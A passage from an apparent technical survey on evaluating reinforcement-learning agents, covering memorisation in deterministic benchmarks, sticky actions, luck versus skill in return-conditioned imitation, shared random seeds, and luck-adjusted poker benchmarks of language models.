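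Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Because the learning algorithm and the test were unchanged, this is good evidence that the lack of variety in the training levels had caused the failure. In a similar experiment, agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. These results make the same explanation more plausible for the zeros in Labyrinth, although only the paths those agents took could confirm it.

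Watching an agent and guessing its goal is somewhat informal. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion, which compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. One is that the policy was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed table of reactions to whatever was in front of it. They speak of goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average over the policy's paths,

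$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) > p_{\text{reaction}}(\tau)$$

They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid world. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a goal-seeking policy had produced them. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it gave 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger, and the result depends on which goals the analyst considers possible.

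A more recent study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, covers over 100 training sequences and over 250 test environments. It finds that conspicuous features strongly influence which goals agents pursue in new situations, and that goals from early training can persist through later training. An evaluator may therefore have to look at an agent's whole training history, not only its most recent levels.

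### Finding causes when the environment is random

Researchers can carry out the same kind of experiment without a deterministic environment if they control the random seed. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, allow both the environment and the agent to be random. They then rewrite each random step as an ordinary function with the seed $\omega$ as an extra input. For the state of the world $w_t$ and the action $a_t$, this gives

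$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega)$$

Fixing the seed makes the whole episode replay exactly, including the agent's own random choices, so an analyst can rewind it, change one thing and let it continue. Déletang and colleagues repeat the experiment with many seeds, typically 1,000 runs, to find out what happens in general.

In one experiment an agent had to collect a pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. During training, the floor was sand when the pill was on one side and grass when it was on the other. A second agent trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents went to the correct side about 99% of the time in mazes that kept the link between floor and pill, so these scores did not distinguish them.

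The analysts then placed the pill independently of the floor. They write $do(R = \text{left})$ for an intervention that puts the pill on the left, which differs from merely observing a maze where it happens to be there. If $T$ is the end the agent chooses and $F$ is the type of floor, the probability that it goes left is

$$P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left})) = \sum_{f} P(T = \text{left} \mid F = f, R = \text{left})\,P(F = f)$$

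The sum averages over both floors at their overall frequencies, which removes the link between floor and pill. The result was 0.996 for the agent with varied training and 0.536 for the other agent. When the analysts changed the floor instead, the agent with varied training ignored the change. The other agent followed the floor almost every time, because it had learned to rely on the floor and was right about the pill only when the two matched.

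Another experiment tested memory. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed the agent which way to turn at the end. Two agents usually turned the right way, although one of them had no internal memory. Partway along the corridor, the analysts pushed each agent over to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still turned correctly in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory turned correctly in 11% of runs after one cue and in fewer than 1% after the other. It had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its own position as a reminder.

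A third experiment resembles the tests with moved goals in Labyrinth and CoinRun. In it, an agent learned to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. When tested, it succeeded 99% of the time in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An agent that had trained with rewards everywhere succeeded about 99% of the time in all four. The first agent's success rate fell as the reward moved farther from its training location, which a single average over the room would have hidden. These differences are far too large to be due to chance in 1,000 runs.

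Repetition matters most when the behaviour is random. In one of the grid worlds, a red and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One leads and the other copies it, but the copier makes a random move 10% of the time. An analyst cannot identify the leader by observation alone, because the agents' moves match equally often whichever one leads. The analyst can instead force red to go left. If blue then goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises from 50% to 82%. If blue also goes left, the probability that red is the leader rises only to 64%, because blue might have gone left anyway. Five such matches in a row would raise it to about 95%.

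## What success in a deterministic environment does not show

An agent's successes are harder to interpret when transitions are deterministic, even though its failures are easier to interpret. An agent that fails in the deterministic maze must have made a mistake. But when it reaches the goal, the evaluator learns only that its actions work in that maze from that start. The agent may have worked out the route from the maze's layout, or it may have repeated a memorised sequence of eight moves. It may also have learned by a method that fails when outcomes depend on chance. Random transitions can expose both weaknesses, but they don't always.

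### An algorithm that plays from memory

An *open-loop policy* is a fixed sequence of actions taken regardless of the state. If the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the best open-loop policy scores as well as the best policy of any kind, because the same actions always lead to the same states.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrated this with an algorithm called the *Brute*. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets programs play Atari games. In its original form it was deterministic, and every game began in the same state. The Brute exploits this as follows:

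1. It records each episode as a path through a tree. The root is the start of the game, and the tree branches wherever the algorithm has tried different actions. Each branch also stores the reward and the screen that followed.
2. When an episode ends, it works back along the path from the last action to the first and updates the value of each one.
3. In the next episode, it takes the action with the highest value at every point. Fewer than one action in a hundred is random, and random actions become rarer at points it has visited often.
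4. If a random action leads to a better score, the update in step 2 carries the improvement back to the root, and the detour becomes part of the path the algorithm follows.

Write $h$ for the history so far, $h'$ for the history after action $a$, and $r$ for the reward. The update is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

The algorithm gives untried actions a value of minus infinity, so $\hat q$ is the best total it has achieved from that point. The true best total may be higher, but it can't be lower. The algorithm needs to try each action only once, because the result will be the same next time.

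In a deterministic game, a given sequence of actions always produces the same sequence of screens, so the Brute's tree is in effect a list of action sequences and their scores. In the toy maze, the Brute would move randomly until an episode happened to reach the goal, then mostly repeat that episode's moves. In a new maze, it would have to start again with an empty tree.

Although crude, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games in an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite. In their own comparison of five games, it beat two standard learning methods in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to both in the other three.

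### Sticky actions

To catch such methods, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the software. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at step $t$, the environment carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

With the stickiness $\varsigma$ set to 0.25, a new action that the agent keeps choosing takes effect on time 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time, and later than that 6% of the time. The agent can also choose a different action while it waits. In the game Q\*bert, where one wrong jump loses a life, a player can choose to do nothing after choosing a dangerous move, and this will probably cancel the move in time.

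The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes of training. DQN is a deep Q-learning agent.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

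Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix, but with them it scored about a tenth as much as DQN. It fails with sticky actions because every delay they cause creates a new history, and it has no data on histories it has not seen before. A sequence with 20 changes of action runs without a delay only 0.3% of the time.

The other learning method, Sarsa with hand-designed features, lost between 1% and 19% of its score. Sticky actions therefore lower scores even for agents that look at the screen. Nobody knows the best possible score in these games, so we can't tell how much of that loss a perfect player would also suffer.

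All the agents in the table also trained with sticky actions, so the Brute's collapse shows that it cannot learn under this kind of noise. For a test of agents after training, Machado and colleagues cite Hausknecht and Stone (2015), who compared an agent that had memorised deterministic games with one that had trained with some noise. A purely deterministic test would have favoured the first agent, which scored higher in the deterministic games but held up less well under several kinds of mild noise.

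### Random starts and other kinds of noise

Researchers had tried several other ways to discourage memorisation, and Machado and colleagues list their drawbacks:

| Method | What varies | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the start | The agent does nothing for a random number of steps | Has no effect in some games, such as Freeway |
| Human starts | The agent takes over at some point in a person's game | Scores from different starts are not comparable |
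| Random actions | A random action occasionally replaces the agent's choice | One wrong move can be fatal |
| Random action length | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | The agent cannot react until the action ends |
| Communication delays | Actions arrive at unpredictable times | Results differ between machines |

Waiting and human starts change only the first state. The game is deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still do well. If there are 30 possible starts, the algorithm has to find 30 good sequences of actions instead of one, which takes longer but is the same kind of problem.

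Random transitions during an episode expose an open-loop policy only if a better policy could recover from them. In the original slippery maze, every slip ends in a pit, so no agent can recover. An open-loop agent that repeats a fixed sequence of eight correct moves reaches the goal 66% of the time, as often as a perfect agent that observes its position. In the modified maze, a slip pushes the agent into a side passage instead, and the perfect agent always succeeds. The open-loop agent still succeeds only 66% of the time, unless its remaining moves happen to lead back to the route.

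### Replaying a recording

Researchers still use tests that an agent can pass by replaying recorded actions. Gavenski and Rodrigues tested this on some standard imitation-learning tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. They recorded one sequence of expert actions and replayed it in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 at which the task counts as solved. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, replaying a single sequence also gave results comparable to the expert's.

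The starting states in these tests were new but hardly different from those used in training. Across 100,000 new MountainCar starts, the distance to the closest training start, measured as the sum of the differences in position and speed, averaged 0.002. Any policy that worked in training was therefore likely to work in the tests too.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, needs more careful control. Gavenski and Rodrigues found the recorded state closest to the current one and copied the expert's action from it. This scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536. Unlike the MountainCar replay, this method uses the current state, and copying the nearest example is a simple form of generalisation. But it works only where the training data contain a similar situation. A learner that matches the expert on Hopper may therefore have learned to do no more than this lookup does.

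### Memorised levels that noise does not expose

An agent can also memorise a level without memorising a sequence of actions. For example, a maze agent might learn the correct move on every tile of each training maze. It could then recover when a slip puts it on a different tile, but it may still fail in a new maze.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to move through mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The highest possible score was 2.1. In the simplest type of maze, agents trained on 10 levels scored 2.1 on those levels and −0.1 on new ones. Agents trained on 10,000 levels scored 2.1 on both. The two groups had identical training scores, even though the first had learned almost nothing that helped on new levels.

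They then made it impossible to learn a general rule by giving each object in each training level a 50% chance of having its reward's sign flipped, so an object that was good in one level could be bad in the next. Each level kept the same flips whenever it came up again. With 1,000 such levels, the agents still scored 2.0 in training, which they could only have achieved by memorising individual levels. They scored −0.1 on new levels.

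Adding noise at test time may not reveal that an agent has memorised its training levels. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had trained without noise and tested them on their training levels with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. The scores stayed high, even for agents that did badly on new levels. When the stickiness was varied, agents trained on 10 levels still performed much the same as agents trained on 10,000. Sticky actions move an agent only slightly off its path, and the neural networks could handle such small changes. Adding noise during training did not prevent memorisation. Random starts improved the scores on new levels a little, but the agents could still fit levels with randomised rewards almost perfectly.

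Sticky actions therefore expose the Brute but not an agent that has memorised its training levels. In these experiments, only testing on unseen levels exposed such agents, and Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

### Robot policies on familiar and changed scenes

Current robot policies show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. The usual test provides 50 starting states for each task. *NF-VLA* (2026) runs each of these states once and reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 episodes, or 98.35%. Some policies sample their actions, so the test is not strictly deterministic, but its short, fixed list of starts encourages the same kind of memorisation.

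*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing at a time: the camera position, the robot's initial pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. The benchmark has 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official procedure trains a policy only on the standard demonstrations, without showing it any of the variants beforehand.

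The table compares success on the standard starts with success after two of these changes. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Wang and colleagues tested OpenPI, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM in 2026, averaging three runs for each. The other two results come from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested the policy ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduced the policy of that name.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | New robot pose | New camera view |
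|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| OpenPI | 96.5% | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 72.0% | 44.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 96.2% | 60.9% |

On the standard starts, all seven policies score within 4 points of each other. With a new robot pose, they range from 7% to 96%. Sampling error can't explain such large differences across 1,550 pose variants. Impossible tasks can't explain them either, since ΔWAM succeeded in 96% of these variants. Impossible tasks could explain some failures under camera changes, where no policy in the table exceeds 71% and some variants may hide too much of the scene.

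High scores on the standard test also give little indication of which policy is more robust. The three policies in the table that Wang and colleagues tested differ by 1.4 points on standard LIBERO, but by 14.6 points in the researchers' average over all the changes except instruction wording. GR00T-N1.7 had the highest standard score, but OpenPI was the most robust, with an average of 85.3% across those changes.

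*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), another modified version of the benchmark, attributes scores above 90% largely to "rote memorization". Experiments by Fei and colleagues partly support this. Success dropped sharply when they moved the target object, which suggests that the policies had learned where to reach. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still reached for the soup. On one of the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with the original one.

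These policies do react to what they see, however, rather than replaying fixed sequences of actions. When Fei and colleagues made all the camera images black, success fell almost to zero, whereas an open-loop policy would have been unaffected. Like the maze agents that had memorised their levels, these policies respond to their surroundings mainly in scenes similar to those from training. Some failures may also occur simply because a policy that has seen only one camera position has had little opportunity to learn how a scene looks from elsewhere.

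The exact scores depend on the set-up. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 70.7% for FastWAM on LIBERO-Plus, but Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) report 50.0% in *One from Infinity*. Wang and colleagues' average excludes the instruction changes, but including them would lower it by less than a percentage point. The two papers may have used differently trained versions of the model.

### Learning from lucky outcomes

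An agent that has memorised nothing may still have learned by a method that works only without chance. One family of such methods is *return-conditioned imitation*, which uses recordings of mixed quality because good teachers are often unavailable. Each recording is labelled with the return it achieved, and a network learns to predict which action someone took, given the state and the eventual return. To get good behaviour, the user then specifies a high return, and the network predicts the actions that go with it. The best-known example is the *Decision Transformer*, which uses the same kind of network as a language model.

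Repeating actions that once led to a high return is sensible in a deterministic environment, because they will do so again. With random transitions, a high return may also come from a bad decision and good luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game in which the agent chooses once among three actions. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average.

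The recordings come from a player who picks each action a third of the time. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Among the recordings with that return, the share that gambled is

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid r=1) = \frac{\frac13 \times \frac12}{\frac13 \times \frac12 + \frac13 \times 1} = \frac13$$

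The network learns these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

$$\tfrac13 \times (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

The user asked for a return of 1, which the safe action would have given every time. The network learns which actions go with a return of 1 from examples that leave out the lost gambles, so gambling looks as safe as the safe action. More data would not help, because the network would only learn the same proportions more precisely.

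Splitting return into skill and luck shows the same mistake. A gamble that wins has a luck term of $1-(-2.5) = 3.5$, its return minus its expected return. Luck averages to zero over all the recordings but not over those with a high return, and the method treats the remaining luck as skill. In a deterministic environment every luck term is zero, so selecting recordings by their return cannot select for luck.

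Paster and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained in this way reliably achieves a goal if and only if selecting the recordings that achieved it does not change the transition probabilities. In the game, selecting the recordings with a return of 1 raises the gamble's apparent chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so the condition fails. It always holds in a deterministic environment, because every transition has a probability of 1 or 0 and selection cannot change that.

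The flaw had attracted little attention because the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so. Paster and colleagues therefore built tests with more randomness. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won about 57% of the time at its best setting. Training it on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve its results. Their own method, ESPER, won 81% of the time.

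"You Can't Count on Luck" also tests agents on Connect Four, against an opponent that left the rightmost column unblocked in 20% of cases. An agent can learn to stack its pieces there and rely on not being blocked. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, ESPER averaged 0.99. The Decision Transformer scored lower, at most 0.2 according to the paper's text and 0.8 according to its table.

ESPER groups the recordings by the agent's behaviour, independently of luck, and labels each recording with its group's average return. In the gambling game, each group could contain all the recordings of one action. The winning gambles would then be labelled −2.5 instead of 1, and a user who asked for a return of 1 would get only the safe action. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment's transitions to form these groups, so it may fail where transitions are hard to predict.

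### What imitating success achieves

A simpler version of the idea keeps only the successful recordings and imitates those. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this method, which developers also use to train language models on their own correct answers. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the recordings, the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

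Here $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average chance of success from state $s$, both under the old policy. An action that succeeds more often than average becomes more common in the same proportion.

Suppose a maze has a shortcut over thin ice that holds half the time, and a longer route that always works. A teacher who picks between them at random succeeds 75% of the time. A third of the successful recordings use the shortcut, so an agent that imitates them takes the shortcut a third of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. It does better than its teacher but still takes an unnecessary risk, although the recordings are enough to show that the longer route is better.

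Russo proves that exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse. At a single choice like this one, the relative improvement is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. In the maze, this is $(0.25/0.75)^2 = 1/9$, which raises the success rate from 75% to 83%. When the success rates are close together, the policy barely changes. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that picks each equally often succeeds 50% of the time, and success conditioning raises this to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

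Repeating the process with fresh recordings can help. In the maze with the shortcut, a second round would raise the success rate to 90% and a third to 94%. With deterministic transitions, one exact round is enough. If the old policy sometimes succeeded, the new one always does, because repeating the actions of successful episodes also repeats their results. A method that needs many rounds when transitions are random can therefore look perfect after one round in a deterministic test.

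Chance also makes small errors in imitation more costly. Successful recordings contain good actions and what Russo calls "lucky draws" from the environment, and an imitator can copy only the actions. In the maze, a third of the successful recordings reach the far side of the ice. The imitator steps onto the ice just as often but gets across only half the time, so it reaches the far side in a sixth of its episodes. Write $M$ for the largest such ratio over all states, which is 2 here, and $\Delta$ for the imitator's excess error on the recordings. Its success rate then differs from that of a perfect imitator by at most

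$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

For $\Delta = 0.02$, this is 14 points in the maze. In a deterministic environment, $M$ is always 1 and the limit is 10 points.

Exact success conditioning is safe only if "success" means what the user cares about. When returns can take many values, people often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds some threshold. Russo gives an example with 100 actions, each with a random return between 0 and 1. One action averages 0.9, and its return is reliably close to that. The others average 0.5, but most of their returns are near 0 or 1.

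At a threshold of 0.8, the good action passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating the successes makes the good action about three times as common. At a threshold of 0.99, the good action passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one about 6%, so the good action becomes rarer and the policy gets worse. If every action always gave its average reward, no threshold could let a volatile action pass more often than the good one.

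### Unseen levels as a remedy

A defender of deterministic tests can reply that testing an agent on unseen levels is enough to catch memorisation without noise. This is true for the Brute, which has no recorded path to follow in a new maze. It is also true for the agents that had memorised mazes, even though noise failed to expose them. Labyrinth and Procgen already test agents on unseen levels.

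The test levels have to differ enough from the training levels that memorised actions don't work on them. The replayed MountainCar sequence passed in 100 episodes with new starting states because one sequence works from nearly all of them. An evaluator can check for this problem by running a replayed recording and a nearest-state lookup on the test levels. If either scores about as well as the trained agent, the agent's success is weak evidence that it learned to do more than replay or look up actions.

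Unseen deterministic levels also hide some weaknesses. For example, the agent that cannot find its way back after a slip would solve all the unseen mazes, because it would never leave the route. The evaluator can still find this weakness without adding random transitions by starting the agent in a side passage.

Testing an agent in deterministic mazes would not reveal that its learning method does not distinguish luck from skill, whatever levels or starting points were used. The problem arises during training, and only when some of the recorded successes were lucky. If the training mazes are also deterministic, there are no lucky successes to imitate, and return-conditioned imitation can do well on any number of unseen mazes. To expose the flaw, Paster and colleagues had to train and test agents in games where chance affected the outcome.

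## Ways to keep chance in the test and still account for it

Some flaws show up only when chance affects the outcome, so an evaluator sometimes needs a test that includes chance. The evaluator can fix the random events in advance, subtract their estimated effect, compare scores with a known upper limit, or repeat the test many times. These methods differ mainly in how much the evaluator has to know about the environment.

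### Drawing the luck in advance

A computer simulates a chance event by drawing a number and looking up what follows from it. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, a paper first published in 2000, use this to turn any random environment into one with deterministic transitions. They write the next state as an ordinary function of the state, the action and a random number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1:

$$s' = T(s,a,\sigma)$$

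For a correct move in the slippery maze, the function is

$$T(s,a,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{pit} & \text{if } \sigma \le 0.05 \\ \text{next tile} & \text{if } \sigma > 0.05 \end{cases}$$

Researchers can draw all the random numbers before the episode begins and count the list as part of the starting state. Each move uses the next number on the list. Every action then has exactly one result, and chance affects only which starting state the agent gets. The agent sees its position but not the list, so its expected return is the same as in the original environment.

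Ng and Jordan draw several lists of random numbers, which they call scenarios, and run every policy on the same ones. This works in most simulators, because their randomness comes from a generator that the evaluator can control. It doesn't work with a physical robot, because nobody can reproduce the chance events that affect it.

Sharing the draws makes comparisons much more precise. In the earlier sample-size calculation, one agent was perfect and the other walked into a pit on 15% of levels. Suppose both now face the same 8-move levels with the same lists of numbers. If a list contains a slip, both agents fail. If it doesn't, the perfect agent succeeds and the other fails only on levels where it walks into a pit. The results therefore differ on about 10% of levels, always in the perfect agent's favour. With separate draws, the weaker agent would do better on 19% of levels because only the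 perfect agent slipped.

The general formula for the variance of a difference between two scores $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance is zero with separate draws and 0.19 with shared ones, so sharing draws reduces the variance from 0.47 to 0.09. By the same standards as before, the evaluator then needs about 70 levels instead of 370 episodes per agent. In the deterministic maze, the evaluator needs about 45 levels. The extra 25 make up for the levels where both agents slip and the evaluator learns nothing about the difference between them.

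An agent tuned on one fixed list of scenarios may work only on that list, much as the Brute worked only on one fixed game. Ng and Jordan prove that using enough scenarios prevents this if the policies considered are simple enough. When there are only two actions, the number of scenarios needed does not depend on how many states the environment has. An evaluator can also keep separate lists for the final test.

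### When the same seed stops meaning the same luck

Suppose two agents have the same seed, and the fifth number on its list causes a slip. One agent makes five correct moves but slips on the fifth and falls into a pit. The other walks into a wall on its fifth move, which uses up the bad number without any risk, and then reaches the goal in nine moves. The worse agent won because its mistake coincided with the slip.

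One remedy is to attach each random number to an event instead of a position on the list. In the maze, the event could be the first attempt to move from a particular tile to the next one. The second agent would then slip on the same tile as the first agent, no matter when it got there.

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) keeps chance in the test of a language-model agent that handles customer requests in a simulated back office, where calls to its software tools sometimes fail. The random draw that decides whether a call fails depends on the tool, the record it is used on and how many times the agent has tried, so rewording the call doesn't change the result. The agents' earlier actions can still change the consequences of a failure, so this method does not give them identical situations.

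Shared draws reduce the noise in a comparison only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that they make no difference when the scores are uncorrelated. If the correlation is negative, they add noise. Suppose a coin toss opens the left or the right bridge, and one agent always goes left while the other always goes right. Each succeeds half the time, but with a shared toss one always succeeds when the other fails, which doubles the variance of the difference between their scores from 0.5 to 1. *DC-Ada* (2026), a study of robot teams, notes that the correlation is typically positive when one policy is a small modification of the other, because their paths stay similar. The method is therefore best suited to comparing two versions of the same agent.

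Shared draws also make it harder to estimate one agent's average. Sakib calls the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from the environment's draws the *luck share*, $\lambda$. If an agent makes $G$ attempts with the same draws, they are worth only

$$\frac{G}{1+(G-1)\lambda}$$

independent attempts. With a luck share of one half, eight attempts are worth 1.8. An evaluator should therefore share draws between agents but use new ones each time an agent repeats a task. The luck share also doesn't separate luck from skill completely. If a fault defeats the agent on some attempts but not on others, Sakib's formula counts that variation as part of the policy's share.

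### A rival who knows the draws

An agent that falls short of the best possible sequence of actions for the fixed list of numbers has not necessarily made an error. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) explains that the best policy for known draws belongs to an "omnipotent agent", which no real agent can match because it knows the outcome of every random event in advance.

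In the slippery maze, a rival that foresees the random numbers would walk into a wall whenever the next number was a slip. If it has 12 moves to complete an 8-move level and there is always a wall beside the route, it fails only when five or more of the 12 numbers are slips, so it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The best policy without foresight cannot tell which numbers are slips, so it never wastes a move on a wall, and it succeeds 66% of the time. An evaluator who took the rival's score as the ceiling would wrongly attribute the gap of about 34 points to flaws in an agent that followed this best policy.

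This is consistent with the argument for deterministic tests, which requires both deterministic transitions and an agent that can observe what it needs. Fixing the list makes the transitions deterministic, and the agent that slipped took an action when a better one was available, but it could not see the list.

An expert with foresight can also be a useless teacher. In Jiang's example, an episode ends with a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's earlier actions determine $p$, which is always at least one half. Jiang then rewrites the ending so that the agent lands in state A with probability $p$ and in state B otherwise. It now chooses between two final actions:

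| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 | 0 |
| State B | 0 | 1 |

The learner cannot tell the two states apart. Its best final choice is always action A, which earns 1 with probability $p$, so its problem is unchanged. The expert knows which state it is in and always earns 1, so it has no reason to make $p$ large, and its earlier actions can be arbitrary.

Suppose a careful approach gives $p = 0.9$ and a careless one gives $p = 0.5$. The expert earns 1 either way, so its demonstrations may all be careless. A learner that copies them then earns at most 0.5 on average, although it could have earned 0.9 with the careful approach. Giving more weight to demonstrations with high returns doesn't help, because every demonstration has a return of 1.

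Jiang warns that this can happen in practice when a planning program supplies the demonstrations. Such a program copies the simulator's state and tries out many continuations before it chooses an action. If the copy includes the random-number generator, the program can base its choices on what will actually happen next, while a network that learns from those choices receives only the screen as input.

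Hidden facts about the present cause the same problem as hidden facts about the future. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a way to generate practice environments for agents, with scores scaled so that a fixed default policy gets 0 and the best policy with full information gets 1. The paper acknowledges that an agent with partial information may be unable to reach 1. A score of 0.8 could mean that the agent made mistakes or that it did as well as possible with the information it had.

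*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) accounts for chance by reporting two reference scores. The first comes from a program that sees the true state, so no agent with partial information can reach it. The second comes from a planner that has an accurate model of the environment but sees only what the agent sees. This is a fairer comparison, but it is not a ceiling, because the planner is imperfect and agents with learned models sometimes beat it.

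### Subtracting estimated luck

An evaluator who cannot control the random events may still be able to correct for them afterwards. The standard technique is the *control variate*. Suppose $v$ is the result of an episode and $w$ is some measure of how lucky it was, such as the strength of the cards a player received. If the evaluator knows the average $\omega$ of that measure, the corrected result is

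$$\hat v = v - c\,(w - \omega)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The correction averages to zero, so $\hat v$ has the same expected value as $v$. Kim and Sandholm give the variance that remains with the best choice of $c$, which is $1-\rho^2$ times the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $v$ and $w$. A tenfold reduction would require a correlation of about 0.95.

When a return is divided into skill and luck, the luck terms can serve as corrections of this kind. In the slippery maze, where the exact values are known, subtracting the luck terms from the return gives a perfect agent 0.66 on every 8-move level, whether or not it slipped. An agent that makes two correct moves and then walks into a pit gets −0.07. With exact values, one episode is enough to distinguish the two agents.

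*AIVAT* extends this idea to poker, where nobody knows the exact values. It makes three adjustments:

1. For each card dealt, it subtracts the estimated value of that card and adds the average over all the cards that could have come.
2. It does the same for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a bluff can happen to come at a good moment.
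3. It averages the result over all the private cards that player could have held, weighted by how likely each was. The opponent could not see these cards and would have acted the same way.

The second adjustment removes the effect of chance in a player's choices, which remains even when transitions are deterministic. It requires the choice probabilities of only one player, so the opponent can be a human or a program whose workings are unknown.

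In a test on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, these adjustments cut the standard deviation of the result by 68%, while correcting only for the cards cut it by 18%. Because the number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, the 68% cut means an evaluator needs only about a tenth as many. The value estimates were crude and could not distinguish most combinations of cards. Better estimates can help far more. In a small practice game, with values taken from the strategies being played, the standard deviation fell by 99.8%.

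The adjustment can change the assessment of an agent. Pluribus lost money overall in its games against human players, but Kim and Sandholm report that the corrected results showed it was superhuman. They do not dispute that conclusion, although they warn about value functions fitted to the evaluation data. They also propose giving less weight to hands where the value estimates are uncertain. This weighting reduced the number of hands needed by up to a further 43%, but it can bias the result.

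*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVAT to adjust for luck when testing language models against a strong poker program. Each model played 5,000 hands. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a margin of 3. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, with a margin of 3.7, so the order of the top two is uncertain even after the adjustment. GPT-4 lost 136, more than twice as much as a player who always folds. The GPT-5.4 test took 636 hours and cost $1,915. Without AIVAT, the same precision would have required about 50,000 hands and cost roughly $19,000.

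*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave language models written advice from poker experts and tested them on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0 with the same advice, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant, even with at least 5,000 adjusted hands for each.

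A score can still miss weaknesses in a model's play after luck is removed. Provost and colleagues note that their program does not adapt to its opponents, so a model can play very predictably without being penalised.

### Random environments with a known ceiling

In most random environments nobody knows the ceiling, but the designers of some benchmarks can calculate it exactly.

Ibrahim and colleagues built noisy control tasks, including a simulated jointed arm and a simulated vehicle, by choosing an optimal cost and working backwards. For every state, the evaluator knows the best action and the lowest expected cost. The benchmark also uses shared draws, so all learning algorithms face the same starting states and noise. The main measure is the agent's extra cost divided by the best possible cost.

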